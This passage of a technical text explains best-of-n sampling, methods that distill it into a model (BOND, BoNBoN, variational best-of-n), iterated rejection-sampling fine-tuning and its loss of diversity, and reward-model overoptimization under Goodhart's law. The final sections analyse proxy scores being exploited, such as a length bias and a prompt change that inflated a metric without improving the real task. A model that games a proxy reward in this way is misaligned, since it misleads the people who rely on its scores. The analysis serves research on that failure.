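The exact form of the best-of-n policy is known except for the percentile F, which can be estimated from a few extra samples. Three methods published in 2024 use this form to train a model that copies the policy more closely than plain fine-tuning on the top-scored responses does. They are BOND (Sessa and colleagues), BoNBoN (Gui and colleagues) and variational best-of-n (Amini and colleagues).

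| Method | What training minimizes | Responses it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on winners | KL(πₙ ‖ π) | Best of n |
| BOND | (1 − w)·KL(πₙ ‖ π) + w·KL(π ‖ πₙ) | Best of n and the model's own samples |
| BoNBoN | α·(loss on winners) + (1 − α)·(squared error in a log ratio) | Best and worst of n |
| Variational best-of-n | KL(π ‖ πₙ) | The model's own samples |

The direction of the KL divergence matters when the trained model can't match best-of-n exactly. In the earlier example of four equally likely responses, best-of-4 returns the top one 68% of the time. Two policies that match it poorly are the untrained base policy and a policy that always gives the top response. Plain fine-tuning minimizes KL(πₙ ‖ π), which is 0.59 nats for the base policy and infinite for the top-response policy, because the latter never gives three responses that best-of-4 sometimes returns. The reverse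 divergence, KL(π ‖ πₙ), is 1.15 nats for the base policy and only 0.38 nats for the top-response policy. Plain fine-tuning therefore tends to produce a model that can give all the responses best-of-n returns but still writes some bad ones. Minimizing the reverse divergence penalizes bad responses heavily but can make the model repetitive.

BOND combines both directions of the KL divergence. The first amounts to ordinary training on the winning responses. For the second, Sessa and colleagues show that the best-of-n policy exactly solves a reinforcement-learning problem with a KL penalty of strength 1/(n − 1) and a reward that is essentially log F, where F is the fraction of the original model's responses that score no higher. The logarithm gives priority to avoiding bad responses, because moving from the 1st percentile to the 2nd raises the reward as much as moving from the 50th to the 100th.

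In a test on news summaries with n = 8, the researchers estimated percentiles from 16 samples per prompt. Weighting the forward and reverse divergences equally lowered both. It also raised the average log percentile about as much as using the reverse divergence alone, while plain training on the winning responses raised it less. The weakness of this evidence is that every measurement uses the reward model that guided training.

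J-BOND, a version of BOND for larger models that needs less compute, repeatedly trains the model to imitate best-of-2 sampling from a slowly updated copy of itself. It compares each new response with two samples from that copy. The response gets a reward of −ln 16 if it scores below both and zero otherwise. A median response scores below both a quarter of the time, so its expected reward is −(ln 16)/4 = −ln 2, which is the log of its percentile (0.5). Google used J-BOND to train several open models, including Gemma 1.1.

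BoNBoN adds information from the losers. If scores are continuous, the best-of-n policy raises the probability of the best response relative to the worst by an average of

(n − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

nats, compared with the base policy. For n = 8 this is 18.1 nats, a factor of about 76 million. BoNBoN trains the model toward this number by penalizing the squared difference. Used alone, this penalty has a loophole: the model can lower the probability of both responses as long as the worst one falls further, and Gui and colleagues found that the lost probability tends to go to very long responses. Adding the ordinary loss on winners closes the loophole.

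They say the best-of-n policy minimizes both parts of the loss, which isn't quite right for the squared penalty. The policy matches the target number only on average, and individual pairs vary widely around it. For n = 2, the policy that minimizes the penalty has a win rate of 65.7% against the base policy, while best-of-2 has 66.7%, a difference too small to matter much here.

With a 2.8-billion-parameter model and n = 8, BoNBoN reached a win rate of about 85%, close to the theoretical 89%. Standard preference training, including DPO, could match this only by moving much further from the base policy, and its responses were sometimes nearly twice as long. The reward model that ranked the training data again judged the responses, so the result shows that BoNBoN copies the best-of-n policy well, but not that people would prefer its answers.

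Variational best-of-n uses only the reverse divergence. Amini and colleagues minimize it with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and show that a simpler objective works about as well:

(n − 1) · E[log F] − KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here n is only a number in the formula, so a larger n requires no extra samples during training. The extra computation goes into estimating F beforehand. On 5,000 movie-review prompts, estimates from 250 samples per prompt were statistically indistinguishable from those from 600. Even 32 samples per prompt, which took ten minutes on one GPU, gave competitive results.

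Researchers trained a small model to write positive movie reviews with several methods, trying many settings of each. They then identified the models that no other fine-tuned model beat on both win rate and KL divergence. Half of these came from variational best-of-n, 42% from DPO, and 4% each from ordinary PPO and BoNBoN. In a summarization test with n = 100, a separate, larger reward model judged the outputs. Variational best-of-n came closest to real best-of-100 sampling, but real sampling did better at every temperature.

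BoNBoN did much worse here than in the tests by Gui and colleagues. This may be partly because researchers often tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. The choice of n may explain more of the difference. Amini and colleagues tried values up to 512, for which BoNBoN's target is about 3,500 nats. For a short review, a model can probably get near that target only by distorting its responses.

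### Which responses make good pairs?

RSO and BoNBoN benefit from showing the model what to avoid. A common recipe for DPO also does this, by pairing the highest-scored of n responses with the lowest, often with n = 5. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) increased n from 5 to 200 for four models based on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The trained models didn't steadily improve, even though more samples should give better top-scored responses, and the instruction-tuned Llama model got clearly worse.

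To find out why, they calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the 200 scores for each prompt. They selected the highest-scoring response, the lowest-scoring one, and those with scores nearest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. They then trained a separate model on each of the 21 possible pairings. The results below are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 instructions with an automatic judge.

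| Starting model | Highest with lowest | Highest with μ − 2σ | μ + 2σ with μ − 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 16.8% | 19.1% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 43.1% | 48.1% | 48.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 15.9% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 33.5% | 34.2% | 32.6% |

Replacing the lowest-scored rejected response with one near μ − 2σ improved all four models by 0.7 to 5 points. In 200 normally distributed scores, about five lie below μ − 2σ, so this rule skips only the worst few responses. Pairs whose scores were too close also did badly. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached only 34.6% when the rejected response was at μ + σ and the chosen one at μ + 2σ.

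Training on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scored responses gave the lowest training loss of the six pairings compared, which Xiao and colleagues take as a possible sign of overfitting. The loss is probably low because the worst of 200 responses is often obviously flawed, so the model can easily tell it from a good response without learning what separates a good response from an ordinary one.

Their practical rule is to choose the highest-scored of all n responses and reject the lowest-scored of five random ones. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, but for normal scores it lies at about μ − 1.2σ on average. The difference probably does little harm, since rejecting the response at μ − σ also worked well for most of the models. More importantly, the chosen response keeps improving as n grows, while the rejected one stays equally bad. With this rule, performance rose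 steadily from 5 to 200 samples, except for a slight drop after 100 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

The benefit of very large n was still small. With 400 samples per prompt, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 49.1% under the new rule and 42.0% under the old one. An earlier study had reported 48.2% for the old rule with only five samples, so the new rule with 80 times as many samples scored less than one percentage point higher.

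## What happens when sampling and fine-tuning are repeated?

A model fine-tuned on top-scored responses writes better responses than its predecessor even without selection, so developers can sample from it, select again and train again. This is an alternative to drawing more samples from the original model, where the gains shrink quickly. How long repeated rounds keep improving the model depends mostly on how varied its responses remain after each round and whether the reward model stays accurate as the responses change.

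### Llama 2's five versions

*Llama 2* describes five successive chat models, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Meta's team collected new human comparisons every week and used them to train better reward models. For each version, the team ran a round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They drew responses from the most recent 70-billion-parameter model, scored them with the best reward model available at the time, and fine-tuned on the highest-scoring responses. They trained the smaller models on the same responses. Until V4, the team used only this method. After that, they also ran PPO on the fine-tuned model before sampling again.

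Each version was trained from the base model, not from the previous version's weights, so one version influenced the next through its responses. Up to V3, the team used only responses from the immediately preceding version, so V3 learned only from V2's. The models kept improving overall, but some skills got worse. The team noticed from reading V3's output that it was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems.

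The team responded by adding the top-scored samples from all earlier versions to the training data. They report that this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, but give no figures. The explanation is plausible, because if V2 rhymed slightly worse than V1, a model trained only on V2's responses would learn to rhyme worse too. Adding V1's poems would restore good examples. But the team didn't establish the cause, and called for more research on forgetting.

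They also worried that the reward models might drift away from human preferences as the chat model was tuned to score well, so they scored responses with a second, more general reward model trained on open-source preference data. The two measures didn't diverge, and the team suspected that the regular updates had helped. This check is only partly independent, because Meta's own reward models had also used such data. As another safeguard, the team had labelers compare responses from the new and previous versions during the next round of data collection.

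When scored by Meta's reward models, the chat model beat ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after V3. The lead was smaller with GPT-4 as the judge, although the final version still won more than 60% of comparisons. Human raters found the two about equal on about 4,000 helpfulness prompts. They preferred the 70-billion-parameter model 36% of the time and ChatGPT about 32% of the time, and called the rest ties.

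The team also plotted the reward distributions of successive versions, from supervised fine-tuning onward, and they shift toward higher scores as the worst answers disappear. They explain that a model fine-tuned on human-written answers also learns from the poor ones, whereas the reward model soon learns to give such answers low scores. Selection alone would produce the same pattern, because the chance that a best-of-10 response comes from the bottom half of the base policy's scores is 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.1%. A single round can therefore nearly empty the lower half of the distribution.

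We can't tell from the plot how much of the shift came from repeated selection, because the preference data, prompts and reward models also changed between versions, and PPO was added near the end. Isolating the effect of repetition would require an experiment that varies only the number of rounds.

### Why t rounds can equal best-of-nᵗ

If each round of training copied the best-of-n policy exactly, t rounds of best-of-n would be equivalent to one round of best-of-nᵗ, as Sessa and colleagues point out. Suppose a response from the original model scores s or less with probability F(s). A response from the first trained model then does so with probability F(s)ⁿ. The best of n responses from that model scores s or less with probability (F(s)ⁿ)ⁿ = F(s)^(n²), and a third round gives F(s)^(n³).

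The table shows three ideal rounds with n = 10, assuming the original rewards are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Rounds | Equivalent to | Mean reward | Gain from the round | Standard deviation | KL from the original model (nats) | Samples per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | best-of-10 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 0.59 | 1.40 | 10 |
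| 2 | best-of-100 | 2.51 | 0.97 | 0.43 | 3.62 | 20 |
| 3 | best-of-1,000 | 3.24 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 5.91 | 30 |

Three rounds use 30 samples per training prompt instead of 1,000, but require three training runs. Fewer samples are enough because a typical response from the first trained model is already as good as the best of ten from the original.

The gains shrink because the spread of the model's rewards narrows. Measured in standard deviations of the current model's rewards, the three gains are 1.54, 1.65 and 1.71, so selection remains just as effective relative to that spread.

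Each round moves the policy by a KL divergence of 1.40 nats from the previous one, but the third model is 5.91 nats from the original, more than the 4.2-nat sum of the three steps. A developer who checks only the distance from the previous version will underestimate how far the model has moved from the original.

Small values of n need the fewest samples for a given improvement. Ten rounds of best-of-2 are equivalent to best-of-1,024 but use only 20 samples per prompt. Sessa and colleagues tested repeated rounds with n = 2 and n = 4 on news summaries, updating the model they sampled from every 1,000 training steps. The reward kept rising, whereas it leveled off when they trained toward a fixed best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 policy. At equal divergence from the original model, the repeated and single-round methods reached about the same reward, as the theory predicts. The same reward model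 guided the training and measured the results, so the experiment supports the calculation but doesn't show that the summaries got better.

### What breaks the ideal

The biggest problem is that fine-tuning imperfectly copies the results of selection. In the RAFT experiments described earlier, the model had a lower reward after all its rounds of training than the starting model achieved with a single round of selection. In the ideal case, two rounds with n = 32 would have matched best-of-1,024 from the starting model.

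Small samples also miss rare responses. Suppose the original model gives an excellent response to a prompt once in 1,000 tries. A batch of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing one, but the first batch of ten has only a 1% chance. Three rounds of ten on that prompt alone will usually miss it. They can match a batch of 1,000 only if the model learns what makes a response excellent from the top-scored responses to many other prompts.

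Random variation between batches can also make responses less varied, regardless of the reward. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) analyzes a model that repeatedly trains on its own samples without any selection. The model's parameters don't change on average, but the noise lowers the expected entropy, a measure of how varied the responses are.

Repeated sampling and refitting can eliminate a good answer by chance. Suppose a model gives each of two equally good answers half the time, and we draw ten responses and refit the model to their exact proportions. If the sample splits six to four, the next round starts at 60% and 40%, and nothing pulls the model back toward an even split. If p is the share of one answer, the expected value of p(1 − p), which is highest at an even split, falls by 10% per round, to about 35% of its original value after ten rounds.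 Once an answer disappears, it can't return. Training on many prompts at once slows this drift considerably.

Repeated rounds with a fixed reward model can lower true quality, even if fine-tuning copies best-of-n sampling perfectly. Three rounds of best-of-10 exploit the reward model's errors as much as best-of-1,000 does, though the small n in each round makes this easy to overlook.

### Repeated choices by people

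Always picking the top-scored response is the strictest form of selection, and people choose less consistently. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied models that train repeatedly on outputs people have picked. One of their examples is the image generator Midjourney, which shows four pictures per prompt. Users enlarge their favorite, and the enlarged pictures go into a public dataset that may end up in the training data of later models.

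They assume that a user picks output i from K candidates with probability

e^(rᵢ) / (e^(r₁) + … + e^(r_K)),

which extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two options. The next model then copies the distribution of the picked outputs exactly.

As K grows, the effect of one round approaches multiplying each output's probability by e^r divided by the average of e^r, which is exponential tilting with β = 1. After t rounds, the factor is proportional to e^(tr), which is tilting with β = 1/t. So t rounds of picking and retraining give the same policy as reinforcement learning from the original model with a KL penalty of strength 1/t. This implicit penalty weakens with each round.

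Each round of this kind of selection changes the probabilities much less than a round of best-of-n. In the earlier example of four equally likely responses that score 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, one round of best-of-4 raises the probability of the top response from 25% to 68%. One round of random choice raises it to only 32%, even with an unlimited number of candidates, and ten rounds raise it to 86%. Multiplying all four scores by ten would give one round of random choice the same effect as ten, but it wouldn't affect best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores.

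Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises in every round by at least

((K − 1)/K) · Var(e^r) / e^(r_max),

where r_max is the highest reward the original model can reach. A model whose outputs vary more in reward is guaranteed a larger gain, and progress stops only when all outputs have the same reward. With repeated rounds, the average converges to its maximum and the variance goes to zero. If the original model gives outputs with the maximum reward a positive probability, the final model is the original one restricted to those outputs.

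In that limit, outputs that tie for the highest reward keep their original proportions relative to one another. If a checker scores every correct answer 1 and every wrong answer 0, ideal repetition removes the wrong answers without reducing the variety among the correct ones. When correct answers become more alike in experiments, the cause must be something this theory leaves out, such as sampling noise or imperfect training.

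Their image experiments used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten categories. In each of ten rounds, they generated 50,000 pictures, selected 2,500 and retrained the model on those. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the picture showed an airplane, the model came to produce almost only airplanes. In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever category it found most likely. This reward didn't specify a category, but the classifier was more confident about some categories than others, and the mix became increasingly uneven.

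### Ways to prevent collapse

One remedy is to keep adding original data. In the version that Ferbach and colleagues analyze, selected outputs make up a share m of each round's training data, and the rest comes from the original distribution. They prove that the average of e^r then stays above its starting value, and that if m is below 1/K, the KL divergence from the original distribution never exceeds

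ln[(1 − m)/(1 − mK)].

With four candidates per choice, the limit is 0.41 nats when m is 10% and 1.39 nats when m is 20%, however many rounds follow. The only requirement on selection is that it multiply no output's probability by more than K. Best-of-n meets this requirement with n in place of K, so the bound applies to it too. But with n = 10, the bound holds only if selected responses make up less than 10% of the data, and rejection-sampling fine-tuning normally uses a much larger share.

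Mixing can work even when the share of selected data is larger than the guarantee covers. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, when selected pictures made up a third of the training data, the categories stayed roughly balanced while the average reward rose and then leveled off. The experiment selected 2,500 pictures from 50,000, which suggests about 20 candidates per choice. If so, the guarantee would have covered a share of at most 5%.

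*Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the same problem for best-of-n. Without mixing, repeated rounds converge to a policy that gives only top-scored responses. In the mixed version, each new policy is a weighted geometric average of the best-of-n policy, the current policy and the original one. The rounds then settle at a policy that no alternative can beat on an objective with two parts. The first part is the average, over a policy's responses, of the logarithm of the share of the settled policy's responses that score no higher. The second part subtracts β times the policy's KL divergence from the original.

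For continuous scores, if β is greater than 1, this process ends at the best-of-m policy of the original model, with m = β/(β − 1). For example, it ends at best-of-2 when β is 2 and at best-of-11 when β is 1.1. The n used in each round affects how the policy reaches this endpoint, but not the endpoint itself. If β is 1 or less, the pull toward the original model is too weak to stop the process.

Using more than one reward can also prevent collapse. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) choose one of two rewards at random for each selection, using the first with probability q. If the rewards favor clearly different groups of outputs, the share of the model's outputs that come from the first reward's group ends up at about q. This is because selecting with the first reward picks an output from its group whenever one is among the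 candidates, however rare the group has become. When the rewards partly overlap, the share can differ from q. If q is 60% and each reward boosts the other's group at most a tenth as strongly as its own, the share ends up between 56% and 67%.

The proof relies on a large number of candidates. If a group has shrunk to 1% of outputs, a sample of ten candidates has less than a 10% chance of including any of it, so a minority style could still disappear by chance.

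In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025) studied repeated selection in which a model's owner and its users take turns choosing outputs. They proved that no process of the Bradley–Terry kind can at once preserve diversity, give both parties equal influence and lead to an outcome that doesn't depend on the starting model. Training several models on one another's output can also weaken or even reverse the benefit of selection, according to an earlier result described in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026).

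### Variety and skills over real rounds

Zeng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B for nine rounds on its own solutions to problems from the MATH benchmark, sampling 32 solutions per problem in each round. One version kept every solution with a correct final answer. Another also used a reward model that scores each step of a solution. Their own method, B-STaR, adjusts the temperature and the reward threshold before each round. The table gives the percentage of test problems each model solved.

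| Training | One answer correct | At least 1 of 32 correct | At least 4 different correct answers among 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 17.0 | 60.8 | 31.2 |
| Repeated rounds, answer check | 23.0 | 57.2 | 38.2 |
| Repeated rounds, answer check and reward model | 23.2 | 62.6 | 39.2 |
| B-STaR | 27.8 | 67.2 | 42.2 |

With the answer check alone, single-answer accuracy rose by 6 points, but the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 32 tries fell by 3.6 points. The model became more reliable on problems it could often solve but lost some that it had solved only occasionally. This limits later rounds, because selection can only pick from solutions the model generates. The variety of equations among correct solutions also dropped sharply. Adding the reward model largely prevented that drop, perhaps because checking only the final answer tends to fill the training data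 with similar solutions.

B-STaR chooses its settings to maximize a score for each problem:

min(c/c*, 1) · c/k,

where k is the number of selected solutions, c the number of different correct ones among them, and c* a target number. Selecting too few solutions lowers the first factor, and letting in wrong or repeated ones lowers the second. Adjusting only the threshold raised accuracy on MATH from 23.2% to 24.6%, and adjusting the temperature as well raised it to 27.8%. The benefit was smaller with the stronger Llama-3.1-8B, where B-STaR beat the best competing method by 1.0 point on MATH and 1.4 points on grade-school problems.

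Losing variety isn't always harmful. A user who asks for the capital of a country gains nothing from varied answers. The Llama 2 team sampled 25 responses to each of ten factual and ten creative prompts at a range of temperatures. In later versions of the model, the answers to factual questions became nearly identical even at high temperatures, while the responses to creative prompts stayed more varied. Twenty prompts are a small sample, though, and losing variety can hurt in math, where an unusual approach may be the only one that works on a hard problem.

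*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives a formal reason why unusual correct solutions disappear. It proves that, under reinforcement learning, correct solutions that were more likely at the start are more likely to gain probability, even when all correct solutions earn the same reward. Something similar probably happens in rejection-sampling fine-tuning, because a solution that is never sampled adds nothing to the training data.

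Skills outside the target task can also get worse. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) reports that code-writing models trained with a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm first improved and then collapsed. Simple self-improvement methods consistently raised the score they targeted but lowered performance on other tasks. The training method differs from Llama 2's, but the result resembles V3's trouble with rhymes, which also didn't show up in the reward scores.

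### How many rounds are worth running?

Most published methods stop improving after three to five rounds, according to Zeng and colleagues. *ImProver 2* (2026) trained a model on preferences among its own rewrites of mathematical proofs. One of the three quality measures peaked in the second round and the other two in the third, after which results leveled off or got worse. The paper suggests that the model had by then learned the most common and useful rewrites.

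Sometimes the decline is steep. *R-Diverse* (2026) studied self-play, in which a model learns from problems generated during training. When a 4-billion-parameter model was trained with an existing method, R-Zero, its average math score fell from 49.1 after the third round to 42.9 after the fifth. With a modified method that penalizes repeated problems and skills, the score rose in every round and reached 52.6. This suggests that a lack of variety caused much of the decline. However, self-play differs from best-of-n because the problems change as well as the answers.

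Yang, Mei and colleagues compared three methods over three rounds, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and using 20,000 prompts per round. Their own method, WIND, approximates the end point of repeated best-of-n but compares only two responses per prompt. The other two were SPPO, which is a related self-play method, and a variant of J-BOND, the repeated best-of-2 method described earlier. The table shows the change from the first round to the third.

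| Method | GSM8K (grade-school math, %) | HellaSwag (common sense, %) | MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIND | 75.8 → 77.2 | 78.7 → 79.3 | 7.99 → 8.20 |
| J-BOND variant | 76.1 → 76.1 | 77.7 → 77.4 | 7.86 → 7.78 |
| SPPO | 75.4 → 74.9 | 79.8 → 80.9 | 8.03 → 7.91 |

Only WIND improved on all three tests. SPPO improved steadily on HellaSwag and finished with the highest score, although the paper says that both rival methods got worse with more rounds. The differences are small. WIND's gain on GSM8K amounts to about 18 more correct answers out of 1,319 problems. Three rounds are also too few to tell whether the improvement would have continued.

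### Collecting new preferences between rounds

In Llama 2's process, unlike in most of these experiments, people compared new responses in every round. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyze DPO in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* and explain why this should help. If all the response pairs come from the starting model, few contain the kinds of responses the ideal model would give, so most comparisons provide little useful information. Drawing new pairs from the current model in each round makes the comparisons more informative as the model improves.

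In this mathematical setting, the number of comparisons needed to reach an error of ε is proportional to ln(1/ε) with repeated sampling, but at least proportional to 1/ε² with the starting model alone. For an error of 0.01, these factors are about 4.6 and 10,000. The result assumes a simple class of models, large enough batches and preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. It therefore supports resampling with new, accurate comparisons, but is weak evidence about repeatedly applying one flawed reward model.

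In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested several ways to run such rounds. They used PPO to train a 410-million-parameter model against much smaller reward models. In each of four rounds, a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model replaced human labelers in comparing new responses to 1,000 prompts. Over the rounds, the small reward models' scores moved closer to the gold scores, and the policies reached higher gold scores at the same KL divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

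Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest comparisons or averaging the reward models from different rounds, although the difference was smaller with larger reward models. Llama 2's team also found that reusing data from earlier rounds helped, but the data they reused were responses for training the policy.

Restarting each round from the original supervised model, much as Llama 2's team restarted from the base model, was the most reliable choice. When training continued from the previous round's policy instead, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The policy had already learned to exploit the first reward model, and by then its responses varied too little for better reward models to correct it. Restarting discards the policy's earlier progress along with its exploits, but the improved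 reward model retains what was learned from the comparisons. Still, some overoptimization remained after four rounds in every setup tested.

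## When does a higher score stop meaning a better answer?

Best-of-n sampling always raises the proxy reward, the score it uses to choose a response. Whether the true reward also rises depends on the errors in that score. Some errors are harmless because selection uses only the order of the scores. For example, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a reward model that adds the same constant to the true reward of every response. Harmful errors change the order of responses to the same prompt, and the harm depends on how large the errors can get and how they relate to the true reward.

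### True reward plus independent noise

In the simplest model, the proxy reward is the true reward plus random noise that has nothing to do with quality. If both parts are normally distributed, Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of proxy reward brings, on average, this much extra true reward:

slope = Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

Suppose the true rewards of responses to a prompt have a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 2. The slope is then 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, and the proxy rewards have a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24.

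| n | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in true reward | Gain with a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.44 | 0.69 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 7.24 | 1.45 | 3.24 |

With this much noise, the scorer needs about 2,000 samples to match what a perfect scorer achieves with ten. But the true reward never falls, even though the noise has four times the variance of the true reward. The gap between the proxy gain and the true gain still widens from 2.8 to 5.8 points, so a widening gap does not by itself show that n is too large.

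### When large errors are common enough to win

Whether a higher score still means a better answer depends on how quickly the reward model's errors become rarer as they get larger. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a 2023 essay by Thomas and Kwa, explains why normally distributed errors are fairly safe. Fewer than 1% of normal draws that exceed four standard deviations also exceed five. Extreme errors are so rare that a very high score most likely comes from a good response with a moderate error in its favor. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score is more likely to come from one huge error, whatever the quality of the response.

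A small change to the noise is enough to make the true reward fall. Suppose the score equals the true reward, which has a standard deviation of 1, except that one response in 100 gets ten extra points by mistake. The selected response then has the following average true reward:

| n | 10 | 30 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in true reward | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

Small batches rarely contain a response that the reward model has mistakenly given ten extra points. A batch of 100 usually contains at least one, and such a response almost always gets the top score. The gain recovers at 1,000 because the batch then contains about ten of these responses, and selection picks the best of them.

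The recovery happens only because every mistake has the same size. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the errors have a heavy tail and the true reward has a sufficiently lighter one, the average true reward of the selected responses returns to that of the base policy as the score required for selection rises. Larger and larger errors keep appearing, and they eventually determine every selection. In the discussion of the 2023 essay, one of its authors notes that independent errors can't push the average below the base policy's. If the errors instead have a tail lighter than an exponential one, and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward grows without limit.

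El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also prove that the tail of the error determines whether Goodhart's law holds. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In its weak form, further optimization is useless for the true goal, and in its strong form, it is harmful.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave 16,000 short texts from Llama 7B-chat scores that were approximately normally distributed. Its scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were harder to interpret, but consistent with a light tail. Light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed too. The researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling overrates. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for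 Llama's own text, but Llama would write it with a probability of only about e^(−1,340), so best-of-n sampling would never encounter it.

In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) use "heavy tail" in a different sense, to mean that many responses score close to the maximum on a scale from 0 to 1. They argue that best-of-n is risky in that case because it selects the most extreme scores, where they expect the reward model to be least reliable. A developer can check for this kind of heavy tail without knowing the true reward, since it depends on the scores and not on their errors.

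### When the errors depend on quality

Real errors probably depend on quality, and light tails then offer much less protection. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The scorer adds a random error with a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward is within one standard deviation of the average, and it scores all other responses exactly. The error averages zero at every level of quality. The table compares this scorer with one that makes the same kind of error on every response.

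| Proxy reward | Average true reward, errors on all responses | Average true reward, errors on ordinary responses only |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.33 |

The second scorer makes fewer errors, yet above a score of about 2 it leads selection toward worse responses. Excellent responses no longer get lucky errors, while ordinary ones still do, so nearly all the highest scores belong to ordinary responses. A score of 4 is within reach of a batch of about 50. At much higher scores, the average true reward climbs again but can't get past 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but among the ordinary responses, those with a true reward near 1 need the smallest errors to reach a given score, so the limit is 1.)

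Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) find in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* that when both the goal and the error have light tails, dependence between them doesn't change the nature of the effect. This seems to conflict with the example above, unless their setting excludes errors whose spread changes so abruptly with quality. They too construct a case of overoptimization, with a light-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed error.

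In language models, dependence can arise when a reward model relies on a feature that only sometimes indicates quality. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better. It may learn to prefer length in general, and selection then favors answers that are far too long. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a similar failure in prompt optimization. One change to a prompt raised a measure called rationale alignment from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating the expected wording, without improving the system's precision at identifying defects.

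### Measuring the decline

Finding where the true reward peaks requires measuring it at many values of n, which would take a huge number of human judgments. Gao and colleagues instead replaced the human labelers with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. In each pair of responses, they always labeled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained each proxy reward model, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept another 10,000 for testing. A 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, fine-tuned on human-written answers, generated the responses. The proxy selected among them, and the gold model scored the one it picked.

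The gold reward first rose with n and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, a simple formula fitted the gain:

R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

Here KL is the divergence of the best-of-n policy from the base policy, which depends only on n, and α and β are constants fitted for each proxy. Multiplying out gives α√KL − β·KL. The first term grows in the same way as the gain from normally distributed rewards. The second term is a loss proportional to the divergence. At large n, each doubling of n increases this loss by about 0.69β, while the first term adds less and less. The gain peaks at √KL = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β).

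For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which corresponds to about 1,400 samples and a gain of 1.25. At 60,000 samples, about 40 times as many, the gain would fall only to 1.16. Halving β would double the highest gain to 2.5, but reaching it would take about 200 billion samples. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore move the peak beyond any practical number of samples.

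The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then tested it with up to 60,000 samples, and it predicted the gold reward well. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to existing data, because they had no results beyond 6 nats when they chose the formula.

Gao and colleagues link the constant α to independent noise, because such noise lowers the slope of the true reward without ever reversing it. They link the loss term β mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, where the score is a worse guide to quality. Kwa and colleagues agree that independent, light-tailed noise can't explain the fall in true reward, and think that errors related to quality probably do. They also mention the possibility that OpenAI's reward models had heavier-tailed errors than the open models they tested.

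Larger proxies did better. Both constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and β fell as the proxies grew, so the researchers could predict the highest gold reward for proxies of different sizes.

More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Going through the same data several times made almost no difference. Guessing gives a loss (the measure that training minimizes) of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.686, four passes to 0.684, and one pass through 8,000 comparisons to 0.655. Proxies with equal loss seemed about equally resistant to overoptimization, whatever their size and amount of data, though the researchers call the evidence weak.

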